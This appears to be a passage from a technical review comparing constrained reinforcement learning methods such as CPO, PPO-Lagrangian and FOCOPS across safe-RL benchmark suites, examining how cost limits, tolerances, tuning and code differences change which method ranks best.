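PPO can also be a poor baseline for return. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointPush1, Tessler and colleagues' RCPO earned 5.30 times PPO's return while meeting the limit. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have learned this task badly. That one task accounts for a third of RCPO's average over 20 navigation tasks. In CRAX, FOCOPS earned 73.3 on Goal at level 2, while PPO earned only 30.0. Zhao and colleagues cap the normalised return at 1 in GUARD, which stops one task from dominating but hides any real improvement over the baseline.

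### When a cost of 0.2 decides the winner

Tomilin and colleagues count tasks instead. In CRAX, a method wins a task if it has the highest return among methods with a cost strictly below 25, and it is safe on every task where its cost is below 25. These are the constrained methods that finished close to the limit on Goal at level 1:

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 |
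| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 |

Under the strict limit, PPO-Lagrangian ranks first and FOCOPS counts as unsafe. With a tolerance of 0.2, FOCOPS ranks first by almost three points. The average costs of the two methods differ by 0.2 per episode.

The experiment can't measure cost that precisely. FOCOPS with its default settings had a cost of 24.8 on this task in one of CRAX's two hyperparameter sweeps and 25.0 in the other. With ten seeds, the 95% intervals on Goal extended about 5% either side of the average, which is 1.25 at a cost of 25. If the intervals for these two methods are equally wide, the data don't show whether either method meets the limit.

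A plot of return against cost would show the results without having to classify each method as meeting or exceeding the cost limit. Each method would be a point with intervals for both return and cost, and a vertical line would mark the limit. On this task, five points would lie close to the line, with FOCOPS somewhat higher than the rest. A table that has to classify the methods could list a method as meeting the limit if its whole cost interval is below the limit, exceeding it if the whole interval is above, and undecided otherwise.

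Results at several limits would also help, because they would give each method a curve instead of a single point. A method whose curve is higher throughout is better whatever the limit or tolerance. Where curves cross, the ranking changes, as it often did in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues. CRAX's published results don't allow this comparison, because Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit only for PPO-Lagrangian.

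### The comparisons from 2019 to 2023

#### Safety Gym

The averages over Safety Gym's 18 environments were:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its violation. On a task with a cost limit of 25 where PPO had a cost of 75, CPO's cost would be about 55. The two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. Ranking feasible policies first puts both methods above CPO, which contradicts the 2017 CPO paper.

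The averages combine results from very different robots. CPO's violation was about 0.35 with Point and Car but 1.065 with the four-legged Doggo, where it exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did. PPO-Lagrangian almost met the limit with Doggo, but its return was 0.0.

#### Bullet-Safety-Gym

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, compared four constrained methods on 16 tasks, with cost limits of 0.2, 10 or 25. PDO in the table is an older method with an adjustable penalty, and the returns are relative to unconstrained TRPO's:

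| Method | Tasks within the limit | Highest cost, relative to the limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| CPO | 13 | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| PCPO | 14 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| PDO | 12 | 5.72 | 0.43 |

TRPO-Lagrangian was the best constrained method on 10 of the 16 tasks. That agrees with Safety Gym, but CPO's results differ sharply. In Safety Gym, CPO had a high return and a large violation, while here it usually met the limit and had a lower return than TRPO-Lagrangian. In two of its three violations, CPO exceeded the limit by 5% or less.

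#### GUARD

Zhao and colleagues set a cost limit of zero and used two seeds. They built every method on TRPO so that only the safety component differed. These are returns and costs on the Goal task with eight hazards:

| Method | Point | Ant | Three-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2 / 7.5 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 19.9 / 23.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.1 |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 |
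| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 21.5 / 16.3 |
| Safety layer | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 |
| IPO | 20.3 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 2.4 / 12.6 |

No method in the table reached zero cost, so ranking feasible policies first can't separate them. If the limit were 25, every result in the table would pass except the safety layer's with Ant, including unconstrained TRPO's with all three robots. Zhao and colleagues instead compare how much cost each method incurs and conclude that Lagrangian methods are safest, while CPO and PCPO stay closer to the unconstrained return. CPO halved the cost with Point and lost almost no return, but it didn't reduce the cost with Ant.

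The paper contradicts itself on methods that correct actions, such as the safety layer. It first describes them as reducing cost more than the other methods, then ranks them as the weakest category for safety. Each statement is true for some robots. The safety layer had the lowest cost on the arm but almost six times TRPO's cost on Ant, where its linear prediction of cost was probably too crude.

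Another reason for caution about IPO's poor results is that its logarithmic penalty is defined only for costs below the limit, and no cost can be below GUARD's limit of zero. GUARD's version must therefore differ from the published method in some way, and a positive limit would be a fairer test.

#### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues ran their methods on 20 level 1 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks with a limit of 25. The table counts the tasks on which each method met the limit. The middle column leaves out navigation results with less than 10% of PPO's return, an arbitrary mark that removes policies which learned almost nothing:

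| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit | With at least 10% of PPO's return | Speed-limit tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| CUP | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| CPO | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| RCPO | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 4 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian has a clear lead in the first column but no lead in the second. On six of its 14 safe tasks, including three of the four Doggo tasks, it earned less than a tenth of PPO's return. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit less often, but when they did, their policies had almost always learned something.

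Ji and colleagues report that all the constrained methods kept average cost within the limit on the speed-limit tasks, which is true only when cost is averaged over all six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average was 0.98 times the limit, but its cost on Humanoid was 2.38 times.

### Why the results for CPO conflict

CPO met its limits in the 2017 experiments and on most of Bullet-Safety-Gym, but not in Safety Gym or on most of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks. The ranking rule can't explain this difference, because an average violation of 0.593 far exceeds any sensible tolerance.

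Leaving out the learned estimate of future danger used in 2017 isn't a sufficient explanation either. Gronauer left it out, as Ray and colleagues did, and CPO still met the limit on 13 of 16 tasks. The estimate might still have helped in Safety Gym.

#### Code

Ji and colleagues provide the most direct test of code, since they ran three implementations of CPO on the same tasks. The table gives costs relative to the limit:

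| Code | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 | Speed-limit tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 6 of 6 |
| OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents | 3.65 | 2.49 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3 of 6 |
| Gronauer's library | 3.30 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.05 | 5 of 6 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit in all 12 navigation results, although the highest cost on each task was about twice the lowest. It exceeded the limit even with Gronauer's library, with which it had mostly met the limit on Bullet-Safety-Gym. The failure on these navigation tasks is therefore not specific to OpenAI's code.

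#### Tasks

All three implementations did better on speed limits than on navigation, so the kind of task clearly matters. Bullet-Safety-Gym also includes Circle and Gather, the two kinds of task in the 2017 paper, and CPO met the limit on all eight versions of these tasks. This supports Ray and colleagues' view that their environments were harder than CPO's original tests.

A task's name doesn't predict whether an algorithm will meet the limit. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPO exceeded the limit on four of the five Circle tasks but met it on three of the four Doggo tasks, even though Doggo was its worst robot in Safety Gym.

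#### Noise and tuning

Gronauer attributes CPO's success to the handling of exploration noise. During training, a policy adds random noise to its actions to explore, which can push a robot into a hazard it would otherwise have avoided. Gronauer reduced the noise steadily to zero over training and evaluated the policies without any. CPO then met its limits, whereas Ray and colleagues had seen it exceed them when the noise was constant.

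Other things changed at the same time. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for CPO on every task and reported the best one that met the limit. A combination can meet the limit partly by luck, and the reported results came from the same four seeds used to choose it. All nine combinations also used a trust region of 0.001 or smaller, while Tangri and Calliess give CPO's default as 0.01. Smaller updates make CPO's approximations more accurate, so they could explain some or all of the improvement.

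The most likely explanation is both harder tasks and less favourable settings. Training CPO on PointGoal1 with each of the four combinations of noise (constant or fading) and trust region (0.01 or 0.001) would separate the effects of the two changes in settings. All four versions would need the same code and new seeds.

The ranking also depends on what researchers measure. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the limit during training than CPO's did. The 2017 paper judged methods by their training curves, so this finding agrees with its conclusion more closely than a table of final costs would suggest.

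### Wins and safe tasks in CRAX

CRAX didn't include CPO, so it can't settle that dispute. Its eight tasks at three levels make 24 cases. The first and third columns below use the published rule, and the others apply a tolerance of 1 and the 10% mark to the same results:

| Method | Wins, cost below 25 | Wins, cost up to 26 | Safe cases | Safe, with at least 10% of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
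| P3O | 8 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 23 | 21 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 1 | 19 | 18 |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods because these methods won most often. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of cases but rarely had the highest return. From this table, a user who needs reliable compliance could reasonably choose PPO-Lagrangian, while one who can check each policy before using it could reasonably choose P3O or FOCOPS.

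The tolerance matters most for CRPO. At level 3, CRPO had the highest return of any method near the cost limit on Reach and Circle, but its costs were 25.0 and 25.3, so FOCOPS wins both under the published rule. CRPO switches goals when cost crosses the limit, so its final cost is likely to be slightly above or below the limit.

#### Safe because it hardly walks

On Lift at level 3, where the six-legged Spider has to walk with four feet off the floor, reward-only PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 135.9. The five methods in the table above had costs between 1.1 and 1.6, so they all count as safe, but their returns were between 0.0 and 0.1, and P3O's return of 0.1 counts as a win.

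These policies did essentially none of the task. The robots may have fallen immediately rather than stood still, since standing still would have earned the reward's bonus for staying upright. The episode ends if the robot's body drops too low, so a robot that fell at once would have almost no return and almost no cost. Episode lengths would show whether the robots fell or stood still.

FOCOPS gained most from this flaw in the count. Nine of its 20 safe results had less than 10% of PPO's return, all on walking tasks that it had barely learned. It did much better on Push, where it ranked first at all three levels. At level 1 it scored 64.3 against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, though the earlier sweeps suggest that tuning would close much of that gap.

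P3O's lead in wins depends on Lift at level 3 and the three cases in which reward-only PPO already met the limit. Without these four cases, P3O and FOCOPS have six wins each out of 20. Five of P3O's six wins are on walking tasks, while all of FOCOPS's are on navigation and Reach. P3O exceeded the limit on Push and Circle at every level, by 0.6 to 4.0.

### Agreement and disagreement across suites

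Results are most consistent across the suites for Lagrangian methods. PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit on average in Safety Gym, and met it more often than any other constrained method in both Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smallest violation in Safety Gym and was the strongest method on Bullet-Safety-Gym and in SafeOR-Gym's industrial tasks. It was less dependable in Safety-Gymnasium, where it met the limit on only eight navigation tasks. Both methods often had low returns, and some of their safe policies have no practical use.

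FOCOPS is harder to rank because it won six cases in CRAX but met the limit on only seven of Safety-Gymnasium's 20 navigation tasks. The strict rule exaggerates the difference a little. On CRAX's nine navigation cases, FOCOPS met the limit in five, and two of its four failures had a cost of 25.1. Its failures in Safety-Gymnasium were much larger, with costs up to 4.49 times the limit.

Longer training in CRAX may explain some of this, because FOCOPS's penalty weight on cost has more time to settle. Implementation also matters. On Safety-Gymnasium's CarGoal1, the original FOCOPS code earned 0.79 of PPO's return at 2.45 times the cost limit, while SafePO's version earned 0.52 at 0.93 times the limit. The original code had both a higher return and a higher cost on all four navigation tasks in that check. The two versions may therefore be at different points on the same trade-off between return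 and cost. Running both at several cost limits would show whether either is better.
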